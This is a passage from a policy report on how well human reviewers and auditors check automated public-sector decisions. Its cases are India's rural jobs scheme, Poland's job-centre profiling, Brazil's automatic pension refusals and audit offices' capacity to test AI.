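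The block official could then let the flags pile up while unpaid labourers gather outside the office, or clear them without examining them, which would release the wages of honest workers and of people on false rolls. Rejecting every flagged entry would be just as quick and would stop the fraud, but honest workers would lose their wages. The ministry doesn't appear to have published a false-flag rate, a time limit for verification or the number of people assigned to it.

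Incomplete identity records are another source of delay. LibTech India found that 9.5 million active workers, about one in ten, had not completed the scheme's electronic identity check by May 2026. It warns that these workers could be marked absent or refused work. More reviewers could help if they had the authority to confirm a worker's identity in person; otherwise they could only confirm that her record was incomplete.

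Allegations of fraud continued after the launch. In webindia123's *How much sin BJP left to commit in name of Ram?*, the opposition politician Jairam Ramesh alleged on 4 November that cloned apps had recorded fake attendance in Sant Kabir Nagar, a district of Uttar Pradesh, after an earlier case in nearby Gorakhpur. He said the government had issued a clarification about Gorakhpur. His claims are weak evidence of whether the new protections work, because he is a party politician and didn't say whether the Sant Kabir Nagar entries came before or after the October update.

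### Social audits as the second line

The scheme's main second-line audit, the social audit, depends much less on photographs. Auditors take the official records to the village, ask the people named in them whether they worked and were paid, and inspect the works. They then present the results at the village assembly, a meeting of all adult residents, where officials have to respond to them.

A social audit can reveal errors that no reviewer could find in the app. Villagers know whether there is a new pond and whether a man on the roll moved to Delhi two years ago. A woman who dug her quota but lost half her wage can also come to the meeting and complain. For the audit to work, auditors need the attendance data. Buddha says that civil society groups asked the ministry to include the app in social audits and that the ministry ignored them. The order to keep photographs until the audit helps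 somewhat, although the public can see them for only 15 days.

Social audits can come too late to stop payments for false entries. An official quoted in Lokmat Times' *Bill to repeal MGNREGA aligns with realities of transformed rural India* (2025) said the new scheme would have two social audits a year in every village council's area. If auditors keep to that schedule, they will arrive three months after a false entry on average, but in Jaisalmer the money went directly into bank accounts within weeks.

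Under MGNREGS, each state was supposed to have a social audit unit separate from the department that ran the works. The central government paid for these units, up to 0.5% of the scheme's spending in each state. LibTech India counts ₹563 billion in wages for 2025–26, and 0.5% of that is about ₹2.8 billion. Auditing 250,000 village councils twice a year would leave about ₹5,600 per audit. Including the scheme's spending on materials might raise this to around ₹9,000.

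At the scheme's average wage, ₹5,600 buys 21 days of labour. A small team of village auditors could do a decent job in that time, but trained auditors cost more than labourers, and the money also has to cover travel, training and the state office. The 0.5% was also a maximum, and a unit that received half of it, or got it late, would have to skip villages or shorten its visits. Current figures for the units' staff and vacancies don't seem to be public, so these sums show what the formula could pay for, not what the units actually had.

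The new act gives village assemblies a stronger role in the audits and access to all records, according to Vikaspedia, a government information portal. Punjabi Jagran's *VB-G RAM G ਯੋਜਨਾ 'ਚ ਵੱਡਾ ਫੈਸਲਾ* (2026) describes three levels of monitoring in which villagers can watch the works directly. This is attractive for a state short of auditors, because villagers are numerous and cost the government nothing. But they may depend on the council for their next job, and a labourer who exposes a false attendance roll may be left off the next one.

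The ministry also has its own internal auditors. In June 2026 it opened a portal for planning audits, recording results and following up objections (Informatics, *International eGov Update July 2026*, 2026). The portal is supposed to let auditors concentrate on risky places. It could have directed them to Sam, for example, if it had included the duplicate counts. It saves some paperwork but doesn't provide people to make the visits.

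The state may also fail to recover misused money that auditors find. Suppose, for illustration, that a state recovers 15% of the amounts its social audits identify. Someone who stole ₹1,000 would keep ₹850 on average, even if auditors found every false entry, unless he also lost his job or went to court.

Auditors report how much money was taken, and the administration has to recover it. Officials must establish who took the money and make them repay it, though the amounts are often small and shared among several people. These officials may be short of time, or may be colleagues of the accused. Where recovery is weak, more auditors would mostly increase the amount of money reported as taken but not recovered.

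The new act gives states more reason to stop fraud, because they now pay 40% of each false wage. But Vikaspedia says the central government can suspend funds where it finds serious irregularities, so a state that exposes a fraud like the one in Jaisalmer might save its share of the false wages but lose the central money that pays honest workers.

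## Poland: job centre clerks and the profiling of the unemployed

Between 2014 and 2019, clerks in Polish job centres interviewed people who registered as unemployed, and software turned the answers into a "profile" that determined which kinds of help each person could apply for. The clerk who reviewed the profile had also typed in most of the answers, unlike officials in India's jobs scheme, who check photographs taken by other people. Clerks could change the profile but rarely did.

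### How an interview became a profile

The government introduced profiling in May 2014 as part of a wider reform of the country's almost 350 job centres. Training, internships and hiring subsidies were scarce, and fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people had received any of these in 2011. The rules for allocating them were loose and varied from place to place. The labour ministry wanted a single method for the whole country.

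Poland's Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) describes a questionnaire of 24 questions in its judgment on the system, *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018). The software answered eight of the questions using the person's registration data, including age, sex, education, disability and time out of work. The clerk asked the other 16 aloud and ticked the closest answer on a list that the person couldn't see. The software gave each answer between 0 and 8 points and used the points to measure the person's distance from the labour market and readiness to return to it. Long-term unemployment, little education and not looking for work all added many points, and a higher total meant a lower supposed "employment potential".

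The shares in the table come from AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article published by a group that studies automated decisions.

| Profile | Employment potential | Share of the unemployed | Help a person could apply for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | High | 2% to 5% | Job placement, plus training, vouchers or start-up money in justified cases |
| II | Medium | About two-thirds | Almost everything the job centre offered |
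| III | Low | About 30% | Special programmes and outsourced services, where they existed |

In practice, the third profile often meant no help at all. According to *E-government in the welfare state* (2016), a report by the Polish digital rights organisation Panoptykon Foundation, 38% of job centres had no programme for people with that profile. Anyone who refused profiling lost their legal status as unemployed, along with any unemployment benefit and free health insurance.

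The software only added up points, without any machine learning, but clerks had to use judgement to choose the answers. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the list of 22 obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness or a criminal record. One clerk told them that she recorded a homeless person's obstacle as "too much competition" if the real problem was the lack of an address, and as a lack of job-seeking and self-presentation skills if the problem was hygiene.

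### How often clerks changed the result

The exact figure comes from a letter that the labour ministry sent to job centre directors in 2015. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report from it that clerks had changed the profile in 0.58% of all profilings. They don't say which period this covers, but it can't be much longer than the system's first year and a half. Later research puts the share below 4% without giving an exact figure, so the rate may have risen. In 2018 the Tribunal still found no complete and current figures.

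The letter also reported that 49.3% of clerks had changed a profile at least once. At least that many knew how to do it, so not knowing about the option can't be the main explanation for the low rate.

Some clerks appear to have changed profiles much more readily than others. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each of these clerks. If a clerk profiled each of them once, a change rate of 0.58% would mean about 1.4 changes per clerk. If those changes had been spread randomly among clerks, about 74% of clerks would have made at least one, but only 49.3% did.

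The Tribunal cites data that Panoptykon collected from 35 job centres in 2015 as showing that clerks in some offices changed profiles fairly often and on their own initiative, while in others they almost never did, or only when the unemployed person applied in writing. Offices with similar numbers of unemployed people differed widely. Their caseloads per clerk may still have varied, but local custom probably mattered too.

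### Why clerks accepted a tool that many found useless

Interviews lasted an average of 5.2 minutes in December 2014, according to ministry statistics, or about 20 seconds for each question the clerk had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that clerks skipped some of the questions. In one office that reported a staff shortage, an interview took about seven minutes and staff saw 60 to 70 people a day.

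The caseload explains these times only in part. A half-hour interview with each of 234 people would take 117 hours, or about three weeks of full-time work. This was impossible in the first months, when clerks had to profile everybody already on the register as well as the newcomers, on top of their other duties. That extra work was temporary, but there is no sign in the 2015 figures that interviews became longer once it ended. Clerks may have become quicker with practice or got used to short interviews.

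Clerks had to type a detailed justification to change a profile, but not to accept the computer's result. They also saw an on-screen reminder that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked time to consider the result in detail, and that they feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

The ministry's handbook discussed clerks' power to change a profile in cases where they sensed that the person had answered insincerely. This presented the power mainly as a defence against lying applicants and gave clerks little encouragement to use it when an honest answer produced an absurd score.

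Clerks don't seem to have trusted the software too much. In the ministry's own survey of job centres, almost 45% said profiling didn't help them direct assistance better, about 35% found it useful, and the rest couldn't say. This makes automation bias an unconvincing explanation for why clerks accepted the software's result more than 99% of the time. The burden of disagreeing with it is a better one. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, also argues that research has concentrated on reviewers' cognitive limits and neglected their circumstances. Her study of the Polish system groups these circumstances into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. According to ITA's *Human in the loop*, an announcement of a seminar she gave in Austria, she does conclude that clerks relied too heavily on the algorithm, but they could have done so without believing in it.

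A lighter workload gave some clerks another reason to leave people in profile III. They might see someone in profile II every week and someone in profile III twice a year. "I don't have to take care of them," one clerk told the researchers, adding that this left more time for people she could help. Job centres with better results also received extra money for staff bonuses, which low-paid employees often regarded as an additional month's salary (Flaszyńska 2020). The bonuses rewarded clerks for concentrating on people who would find work anyway. Moving someone to profile II only allowed that person to apply for scarce places, so a conscientious clerk might reasonably have wondered whether the justification was worth writing.

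### What the 0.58% can and cannot prove

The low override rate is hard to interpret because nobody measured how many profiles were wrong. A wrong profile is also hard to define. Under the law, a profile was supposed to match a person's needs, but the ministry had tuned the formula to divide the unemployed in fixed proportions. It first aimed to put 20% in profile I, 60% in II and 20% in III, and later changed the targets to 15%, 70% and 15%. About 30% ended up in profile III.

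The retuning of the formula gives a rough check on the clerks' review. The ministry expected it to affect the profiles of more than 10% of the unemployed, although their circumstances had not changed. If each person had one right profile, at least one version of the formula was wrong about everyone the two versions classified differently. These errors were split between two versions, so one version must have been wrong about at least 5% of people. If clerks changed 0.58% of profiles under that version, they corrected at most about 12% of its errors. This is decent evidence of weak review, but it depends on the ministry's estimate and on the 2015 override rate. If clerks had changed 4% of profiles, they could have corrected up to 80% of the errors, and the calculation would be little evidence of weak review.

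The 0.58% rate also leaves out whatever clerks did before the software calculated the score, so it doesn't prove that the software made nearly all the decisions. A clerk who thought a man needed profile II could tick the answers that would put him there without having to justify anything, and some clerks did choose answers with the result in mind. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) describes some clerks who treated the computer as the ultimate decision-maker, and others who treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted it to what the unemployed person expected.

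Adjusting the answers is a poor substitute for review because it can harm a person as easily as help, and it leaves almost no trace. The person didn't see which answers the clerk had ticked. The minister argued before the Tribunal that an appeal body would have to judge a conversation that nobody had recorded. The ministry could have run a back-check on the interviews by having a second clerk interview 400 people again without knowing their first profile. At half an hour each, this would have taken 200 hours. It would have shown how often the profile depended on who asked the questions, though not which clerk was right.

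### Correction from outside

Panoptykon asked the ministry for the questionnaire and the scoring rules. The ministry refused, saying the algorithm was not public information. A similar refusal in Telangana left Amnesty trying to test a commercial product instead. In Poland, an administrative court ruled in April 2016 that the rules were public, and Panoptykon put them online. People could then see how the system scored them, and some used this to game the result, as the ministry had feared.

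The national audit office, the Najwyższa Izba Kontroli, examined profiling as part of a general review of the job centres. AlgorithmWatch reports that the office found the system ineffective and said it could lead to discrimination. The scoring treated women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to profile III. Auditors can find this kind of problem without observing interviews, because the same scoring rules apply to everyone.

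Poland's data protection authority had criticised the plan before it became law, to little effect. In January 2018 it told the Tribunal that the law didn't rule out fully automated profiling and provided none of the safeguards this would require. It also doubted that consent was voluntary when people who refused lost their unemployed status.

The ombudsman, Adam Bodnar, wrote to the labour minister about profiling in May 2016, and in December he took the case to the Constitutional Tribunal. He argued that people had no adequate way to challenge their profile, and that the rules on collecting their personal data belonged in an act of parliament, not in the minister's regulation.

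On 6 June 2018 five judges unanimously rejected the first complaint and upheld the second. The Tribunal held that a profile was not an administrative decision in itself, though it could be a condition for later decisions. People could therefore challenge it only indirectly. One woman had done so after a job centre refused her a study grant because it had put her in profile III four months earlier. In 2016 a court in Poznań overturned the refusal, holding that officials must not apply the computer system mechanically and should have updated her profile. A year earlier the same court had ruled against a man who complained that the recorded answers were the clerk's and not his own. The judges had a recording of his interview and concluded that he had obstructed the interview.

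The Tribunal also sent parliament and the minister a list of gaps in the law (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, *Postanowienie z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt S 3/18*, 2018). One was that no legal provision stated whether a clerk could correct the computer's result. Clerks' power to do so rested entirely on a handbook and an option in the software.

The government could have tried to save the system by moving the data rules into an act of parliament. The Tribunal had not found that the scores were wrong, and it allowed twelve months before the unconstitutional provision lapsed. The government chose to abolish profiling instead, with an end date of December 2019. Flaszyńska attributes the decision mainly to the judgment and to an evaluation in job centres, 80% of which wanted the system changed. The clerks therefore influenced the outcome, but through a survey in which they could disagree without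 risk to themselves.

Outside scrutiny needed far fewer people than proper interviews in almost 350 job centres would have, but it was slow. Profiling ran for about five years, including the year after the Tribunal found its legal basis unconstitutional. Ending it did not help people who had already missed a course or a grant because of a wrong profile, and nobody seems to have tried to find and compensate them.

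Poland's administration is stronger than those in the other cases. Its ministry could time interviews to a tenth of a minute, and the reviewer sat across the desk from the person concerned and had the authority to change the result. Front-line review still appears to have been weak, and some explanations that apply in other cases, such as South Africa's ban on new evidence, can be ruled out here. The job centres themselves fit the definition of low capacity because they had 234 people per clerk and too little money for the help they were supposed to provide.

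The outside correction may be harder to reproduce elsewhere. It relied on an organisation willing to sue for the scoring rules, an ombudsman who could go directly to the constitutional court, and a government that dropped the system after losing. A state with few auditors could at least publish its scoring rules from the start, which costs almost nothing and lets outsiders do some of the checking.

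## Brazil: automatic benefit refusals and the federal audit court

Brazil's social security institute, the Instituto Nacional do Seguro Social (INSS), lets software refuse claims that no official has opened, whereas Polish clerks saw each profile before it took effect. But Brazil has an estimate of how many decisions are wrong, which Poland lacked. The estimate comes from the national audit office, the Tribunal de Contas da União (TCU). The TCU is called a court because its members, known as ministers, vote on rulings and can give agencies binding orders.

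### From the queue to the software

People apply to INSS for pensions, maternity pay and other benefits by phone or through the Meu INSS app and website. According to O Popular's *Fila do INSS cai para 1,55 milhão em julho* (2026), 3.13 million claims were waiting in February 2026. By July, INSS had cut the queue to 1.55 million in a drive to clear it before the elections. InfoMoney's *Fila do INSS cai para 1,6 milhão de pedidos de benefícios* (2026) reported that 1.231 million of the claims waiting in mid-July depended on INSS alone, while the rest depended at least partly on someone else.

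INSS has lost many officials to retirement and had 18,785 active staff when Imenes (2025) reported on it. From January to May 2026 it decided about 1.35 million claims a month, or 72 per employee, including those who never handle claims.

Software decided 2.2 million claims in 2023, 70% more than the year before, according to the news agency Folhapress. INSS set a target of deciding 55% of completed claims automatically by the end of 2025, and both refusals and grants count toward it. INSS also aims for 50% automatic grants, but Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* reports that the TCU found no significant progress toward that target.

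INSS's *Automação da análise dos requerimentos de benefícios* (2026), an internal audit, describes how the software works. The claimant answers questions on a form and can attach documents. The software compares the answers with government databases, mainly the national register of employment and contributions, and labels the claim with the features it finds. A combination of answers, attachments and labels is called a scenario. If a new claim fits a scenario already in the system, the software follows that scenario's script, which may grant the benefit, refuse it or ask for another document. Machine learning helps find new scenarios by grouping similar claims in the queue.

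The institute had no formal specification of its scenarios, so an auditor couldn't simply read the rules. The federal comptroller's office (CGU) had warned in 2023 that the team developing and monitoring the scenarios was small for such an important project.

In the first half of 2025 the software decided 543,419 claims for six types of benefit and refused 280,231 of them, or 52% (Andrade, 2026). These figures exclude claims decided by officials, so they don't show that most pensions are now refused automatically. The article's headline, *Maioria das aposentadorias já é negada de forma automática*, makes that claim.

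The internal auditors examined 261 automatic refusals and found that 110 resulted from answers on the form that contradicted the claimant's own attachments or the contributions register. For example, a man might tick "no" when the form asks about farm work, because he thinks it means paid employment, and still attach papers from his rural workers' union. The software acts on the "no", but an official who opened the file would probably notice the contradiction. South Africa's tribunal couldn't find most errors because the evidence wasn't in the file, but in Brazil it often is, so more reviewer time could help.

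The software also refused claims from some rural workers whose self-declared years of farming were still unconfirmed, although INSS's rules required it to send those claims to an official.

### After a refusal

A refused claimant can make a new claim, appeal to the social security appeals council or go to court. Folhapress reports that claimants must wait 30 days after a refusal before making a new claim. They then rejoin the queue. At 1.35 million decisions a month, July's queue would take about five weeks to clear, so a wrong refusal followed by a successful new claim delays the benefit by at least two months. With February's queue, the delay would have been more than three months.

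Lawsuits can take far longer. Imenes describes a woman who applied for a rural pension in December 2020, aged 97, after INSS had refused her first claim, made in 1985. A court recognised her right in March 2025. People who win an administrative appeal also have to wait for their benefit to start. Macario (2026), in *Benefícios do INSS podem sair mais rápido após recurso*, describes a change meant to shorten that wait.

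Even a wrong refusal takes a claim out of the queue immediately, but the work comes back later, often to somebody else. Court orders accounted for 16.2% of the benefits granted in the general pension scheme in 2023, and the TCU counts errors by INSS among the main causes of litigation. However, suing over claims was common before most of the automation. In 2019 a TCU official said that 1.4 million of about 4 million ungranted claims had gone to court, according to Informe Manaus' *CDH debatedores mostram preocupação com judicializações no INSS*.

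INSS also has to redo much of the work. Folhapress reports that, in the TCU's sample of refused claims, 27% of people got the benefit through a review, 13% through the courts and 37% through a new claim. If only about one refusal in eight was wrong, these percentages are too high to be shares of all refusals, so they probably describe people whom INSS had wrongly refused. If so, new claims corrected nearly three times as many errors as lawsuits did. Each person who filed a new claim would count in the monthly figures as two claims received and two decided, which makes INSS look more productive.

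INSS could have an official check every automatic refusal before sending it. At half an hour each, checking the 280,231 refusals from the first half of 2025 would take 140,000 hours, or about 195 people with 120 usable hours a month. That is roughly 1% of the institute's staff. If 11% of the refusals were wrong, as the TCU found for early 2024, and the officials caught every error, each correction would take about four and a half hours of staff time. A lawsuit probably costs the state more than that staff time, but INSS doesn't pay for the judge or the government's lawyers. Processing a new claim probably costs less than the staff time for a correction. INSS itself may therefore spend less if it refuses first and waits for people to apply again.

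### What the TCU found

The TCU audited claims that officials refused in 2023 and claims that software refused between January and May 2024. It judged 13.2% of the manual refusals and 10.94% of the automatic ones to be wrong. Folhapress does not report the sample sizes or who reviewed the cases. The TCU left out incapacity and welfare benefits, among others, partly because its team was short of people and time.

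Imenes adds the two rates, 10.94% and 13.2%, and reports that 24.14% of refusals were wrong. But the rates are shares of two separate groups, so the combined rate must lie between them.

The institute replied that it gets about 92% of its decisions right. It cited Supertec, its own programme for re-examining samples of decisions, which had upheld 91.8% of almost 30,000 results. This can be consistent with the TCU's findings because the institute's figure includes grants, which supervisors hardly ever reject. In random samples of claims from December 2020 to May 2021, Supertec's supervisors rejected 7.8% of all decisions but 12.8% of refusals (253 of 1,979).

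| Decisions checked | Period | Share judged wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All decisions (Supertec) | December 2020 to May 2021 | 7.8% |
| Grants only (Supertec) | Same | 1.6% |
| Refusals only (Supertec) | Same | 12.8% |
| Manual refusals (TCU) | 2023 | 13.2% |
| Automatic refusals (TCU) | January to May 2024 | 10.94% |
| Manual refusals (Supertec sample used by the TCU) | Review cycles from October 2025 and January 2026 | 16% |

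The last row comes from a TCU ruling of 19 August 2026. Lourenço (2026), in *TCU aponta 16% de negativas de benefícios indevidas no INSS*, reports that the rate was mostly between 11% and 13.5% in earlier cycles and that the increase was statistically significant. The ruling doesn't say whether INSS reopened the cases reviewers found to be wrong.

INSS (2026) told the news organisation Agência Pública that its conformity index for 2025 was 84%. In 2021 such figures also counted procedural faults that didn't affect the result, and about 77% of cases were in order on that basis. The institute's paperwork may have improved while its refusals got worse.

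The TCU's orders after the refusals audit mostly concerned working conditions. INSS had to match its productivity targets to the difficulty of the work, and adjust them quickly when its computer systems failed. It also had to give officials better training and faster technical advice. (Many had been asking colleagues on WhatsApp because official answers took too long.)

In June 2026 the TCU gave INSS, the pensions ministry and Dataprev, the state technology company, 180 days to change the automatic system. Brasil 247's *TCU determina que INSS adapte sistema de concessão automática de benefícios* (2026) says the change is meant to give claimants the most advantageous benefit available to them. Automatic grants can also be wrong. In 50 of 60 claims that the internal auditors examined, the monthly income shown to the claimant during the application differed from the amount INSS later calculated.

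### Whether the software is better than the officials

According to the TCU's figures, the software made slightly fewer mistakes than the officials. But the software usually decides the simpler claims and leaves those with complicated documents to officials, so it could be worse at every kind of claim and still have the lower overall error rate. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 5% of simple claims and 17% of difficult ones, and 70% of their claims are difficult. Their overall error rate is 13.4%. If the software wrongly refuses 10% of simple claims and 20% of difficult ones, but only 10% of its claims are difficult, its overall rate is 11%.

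The 10.94% may also be too low. The TCU found that a further 28.64% of automatic refusals had inconsistencies that could have led to a wrong result. If all of those refusals were wrong, the software's error rate would be almost 40%. The true figure depends on how many of those claimants were entitled to the benefit, and finding that out would require asking for the missing information.

To compare the software with officials properly, INSS could take a few hundred claims that the software is about to decide and have officials decide them too, without seeing its answers. An independent reviewer would then settle the disagreements. This wouldn't show how well the software would handle the claims that now go straight to officials.

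As software handles more of the simple claims, the claims left to officials become harder on average, so the officials' error rate can rise even if they work just as carefully. The TCU pointed this out when it told INSS to reconsider its targets. This change in the mix of claims could explain part of the increase to 16%.

### Points, bonuses and quick refusals

INSS officials have productivity targets that affect their pay. They can also earn bonuses for handling claims beyond their normal work, through the Programa de Gerenciamento de Benefícios. The programme covered 388,900 claims in 2026 up to March, perhaps one in eight of all those decided.

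When a claim lacks a document, the official can ask for it and decide later, or refuse the claim immediately. If asking and then deciding takes an hour in total, and refusing takes 20 minutes, an official paid by the case earns three times as much per hour by refusing. Aroldo Cedraz, the TCU minister in charge of the audit, made the same argument. Giving proper reasons for a refusal also took longer, but the points system didn't reward it.

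Some evidence suggests that officials use refusal as a shortcut. In the 2021 samples, refusals were found to be wrong eight times as often as grants. However, the form let supervisors reject a grant only if there were signs of an irregularity, while they could reject a refusal without any. This probably made grants look more accurate than they were.

Officials told the TCU that management valued productivity much more than quality, and 40% said they usually worked beyond their hours to meet their targets. Only 19% said the volume of work harmed the quality of their analysis. Officials may be reluctant to admit to poor work, but their answers support the theory less strongly than Cedraz's remarks suggest.

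INSS cleared its queue without refusing a larger share of claims. O Popular's figures show that monthly refusals rose by 66.5% between 2021 and the first five months of 2026, but grants rose by 72.5%, so the share refused fell slightly, from 50.3% to 49.4%. *INSS nega metade dos pedidos de auxílio, licença e aposentadoria* (Andrade, 2026) gives a similar 49.6% for 2026. Speed could still have made individual decisions worse, and the 16% is consistent with that.

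INSS's *Relatório de Avaliação do Plano Anual de Ação 2025* mentions that programmes essential for productivity were temporarily suspended that year. If the bonus was among them, INSS could run a better test by comparing the same officials' error rates before, during and after the suspension. It doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

Borges (2026), in *TCU mantém benefícios do INSS em lista de alto risco*, reports that the INSS pointed to its shorter queue when the TCU kept INSS benefits on its list of high-risk public programmes in August 2026. The shorter queue is an improvement for people who were waiting, but it doesn't address the finding about wrong refusals.

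### 120 reviews done again

An earlier audit by the TCU and INSS's internal auditors, covering January 2021 to March 2022, examined Supertec itself. It found that 57% of the officials who completed claims in 2021 had none of their work checked for quality. The others had fewer than two cases checked on average, or 0.2% of those they completed. Managers were supposed to review the officials' work regularly but didn't. According to the TCU, INSS had not prioritized quality control because doing so would have left less capacity to reduce the queue.

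The auditors then rechecked a random sample of 120 Supertec reviews, covering three types of pension, by answering every question on the supervisors' form again. They disagreed with the supervisor's conclusion in 82 cases (68.3%). In 73 of these, they disagreed only about whether the file needed correcting, which did not affect the benefit decision. In the other nine, they disagreed about whether INSS had been right to grant or refuse the benefit.

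The nine disagreements make up 7.5% of the 120 cases, about the same as the 7.8% of decisions that supervisors had rejected. If all nine were wrong decisions that a supervisor had approved, the true error rate was about 15% and supervisors caught only about half of the errors. If some were correct decisions that a supervisor had rejected, supervisors caught a larger share. The estimate is rough because there are so few cases, and the TCU's own range for the disagreement rate is 2.9% to 12.1%.

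The supervisors' mistakes seem to have come more from the lack of training and the review form than from a lack of time. About 35 supervisors completed 469 reviews a month, or 13 each, although they may have had other duties. None of the 11 the auditors interviewed had been trained for the task. They disagreed about when a fault required a correction, and the software let them finish a review with questions left blank, which they did in 58.3% of the sample. More supervisors with the same form and no training would probably have made the same mistakes.

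The auditors also checked which claims could enter Supertec's samples. INSS was supposed to draw a sample every month but drew only two in 2021, so nobody randomly checked any claim completed between June and December. The second sample left out all 116,580 maternity claims from rural workers because somebody had dropped a service code from the selection command. The auditors reported the missing code on 19 July 2022, and INSS told them three days later that it had restored the code.

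## National audit offices: few people able to audit AI, and attempts to share them

Brazil's national audit office re-examined refused claims, which produced an error rate that can be debated. Such audits appear to be rare. They require a combination of skills that a single audit team seldom has, and that the entire audit office of a small country may lack.

### What an audit of an AI system takes

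Before a national audit office can examine the software that refuses child grants, its auditors have to find out that the software exists, and asking the ministry for a list may not work. EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), a joint audit by twelve members of the European association of audit offices, describes gaps in the records of two countries. Estonia's official list has more than 130 AI systems, but experts told the auditors that many of them aren't AI, and the list doesn't cover recent developments. In Lithuania, 13 of the 14 ministries replied to the auditors, and none of them collected data on AI in the systems it managed. Auditors therefore have to read purchase records and software budgets, and talk to the people who run each programme. An experienced auditor can do this without knowing any machine learning. It helps to ask about automated decisions instead of "AI", because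 software that only compares registers may be missing from an AI list and still refuse thousands of people.

Auditors need access to the data, the decision logs and the supplier's contract. Even if the law lets them demand the ministry's papers, the contract may not oblige the supplier to run tests for them. A lawyer has to read the contract, and a database specialist has to check that the extract from the ministry is complete. Auditors may also have nothing left to test if they arrive after a system has stopped working. North Macedonia's government launched a digital assistant for investors in 2023 at a cost of €150,000, but it no longer works, partly because the government didn't renew the contract with the company that maintained it.

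To test the outputs, the auditors draw random samples of approvals and refusals. People who know benefit law decide each case again without seeing the software's answer, and a statistician works out the error rates. A few hundred cases are enough for an overall rate, but checking for discrimination takes many more. If the software wrongly refuses 15% of rural applicants and 10% of the others, the auditors need about 680 cases from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At half an hour each, those 1,360 cases take 680 hours. For a machine-learning system, the auditors also need a programmer who can change one detail in a record, such as the address, and see whether the result changes.

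Auditors can start testing the human review with the logs, which may record how many seconds passed between opening a file and signing it off. A better test is to plant errors among the real cases. If auditors plant 100 wrong refusals and the reviewers catch five, the true detection rate is probably between 2% and 11%, which is precise enough to conclude that the review isn't working. Whoever designs the test has to know the office's routine well enough to invent believable cases, and must keep the invented refusals from triggering real letters or payments. A former caseworker and someone trained in running experiments could design the test together.

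Finally, the auditors check whether the agency fixed the problems. This is ordinary audit work, except that they should also repeat the sample, since an agency can retrain all its reviewers without lowering its error rate. Follow-up can take years. Lithuania's auditors reported on AI in the public sector in May 2025. The National Audit Office of Lithuania's *International audit* (2026) lists some measures as finished but others as due only by 2028–2030, when the ministries may already have replaced the systems.

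### Using AI to audit

Audit offices also use AI in their own work, but this does not necessarily mean they can audit it. For *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*, an OECD paper published in May 2026, Heyaca and Pallotta consulted 15 audit institutions in 14 countries and the European Union. Digital Watch's *OECD finds audit institutions are building AI capacity but struggling to scale* reports that 87% had at least one AI tool in production, 87% offered staff training in AI, 80% had internal guidelines and 67% had a formal strategy.

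The 87% is 13 of 15 institutions. The tools search procurement records for odd payments, extract data from documents, or draft and translate text. An office with one translation tool would count towards the 87%, even if nobody there could test a benefit system.

In a more ambitious example, the Dutch audit office relied heavily on AI to find where subsidies for saving energy overlapped with measures that were already compulsory (Ligthart, Lampers and colleagues, 2026, *Using AI and Data Analysis in a Performance Audit to Determine Overlap*). The office was using AI to audit public spending. Auditing an AI system is a different task, and could be done without any AI by people who know the law reviewing refused claims.

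Building AI tools for auditors and testing the AI that ministries use require overlapping skills. Someone who has built a tool for finding odd payments can query a large database and knows that models make mistakes, so she would be a good recruit for the testing. However, Heyaca and Pallotta list limited in-house technical expertise among the main obstacles to audit offices' own AI projects, so the same few people may have to choose between the two jobs.

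### What the twelve offices asked

The twelve offices in the joint audit came from the three Baltic states, Poland, Slovakia, Romania, Albania, North Macedonia, Italy, France, Switzerland and Israel. They worked together from May 2024 to December 2025, and Israel's office coordinated the work from planning to publication. They voted on topics through an online form, settled on nine, and expanded these into 92 questions on areas such as strategy, budgets, cloud computing, data sharing, cybersecurity and staff.

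Each office collected the answers in its own country. Latvia's auditors invited 119 state institutions to take a survey and heard from 83, while North Macedonia's carried out a full performance audit with recommendations. The coordinators grouped the open-ended answers under common terms to compare countries, and the other offices commented on the draft. The offices met ten times to coordinate the work, and the meetings included lectures on AI. Some offices could not answer every question, so some published percentages cover only six or nine countries.

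Eleven of the twelve named a shortage of people and digital skills as a barrier to AI in the public sector, making it the most commonly named barrier. All nine that answered a question about industry reported too few AI experts there, and seven of nine reported too few researchers. None of the 92 questions covered how many people in audit offices could test an AI system, but the shortage still affects those offices because they have to recruit from the same small group of experts as ministries and companies.

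The joint audit examined how prepared governments were and didn't test any system. The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Parallel audit of 12 countries on the implementation of artificial intelligence solutions* (2026) also describes it as a comparison of preparedness. The questions that come closest to testing are about whether the government requires bias audits before a system goes into use, how many projects have had a formal risk assessment, and how officials evaluate results. An office could answer all of these without opening any case files. The audit has no question about how often officials catch a system's mistakes.

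The answers suggest that auditors can't count on agencies to have measured errors already. More than half of the governments had no mechanism for evaluating the results of their AI projects. Of the six countries that named the indicators they used, five measured productivity or the use of resources, but only two measured accuracy.

A questionnaire made sense for some participants. In North Macedonia, a public innovation fund had supported 48 projects with AI elements, worth about €6.1 million, between 2018 and 2023, and none was in use in the public sector. The auditors concluded that the public sector wasn't ready for AI because it lacked a strategy, a legal framework, money, infrastructure and staff. They also found the data protection agency had too little capacity to supervise. Albania's part is harder to judge, since the joint report mostly gives percentages without naming countries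 and contains no separate Albanian report.

Other participants could have gone further by deciding cases again. At half an hour each, 400 cases would take one office 25 working days, or all twelve offices a total of 300 days if each had a suitable system. That seems feasible in an audit that lasted 20 months, although the offices would have needed access to personal files and the results would have been hard to compare across countries.

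### How little the public figures show about poorer countries

The national audit offices of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably have a severe shortage of people who can audit AI. Nobody can say how severe it is, because there seems to be no published count of these people or comparison of their pay with what software companies offer.

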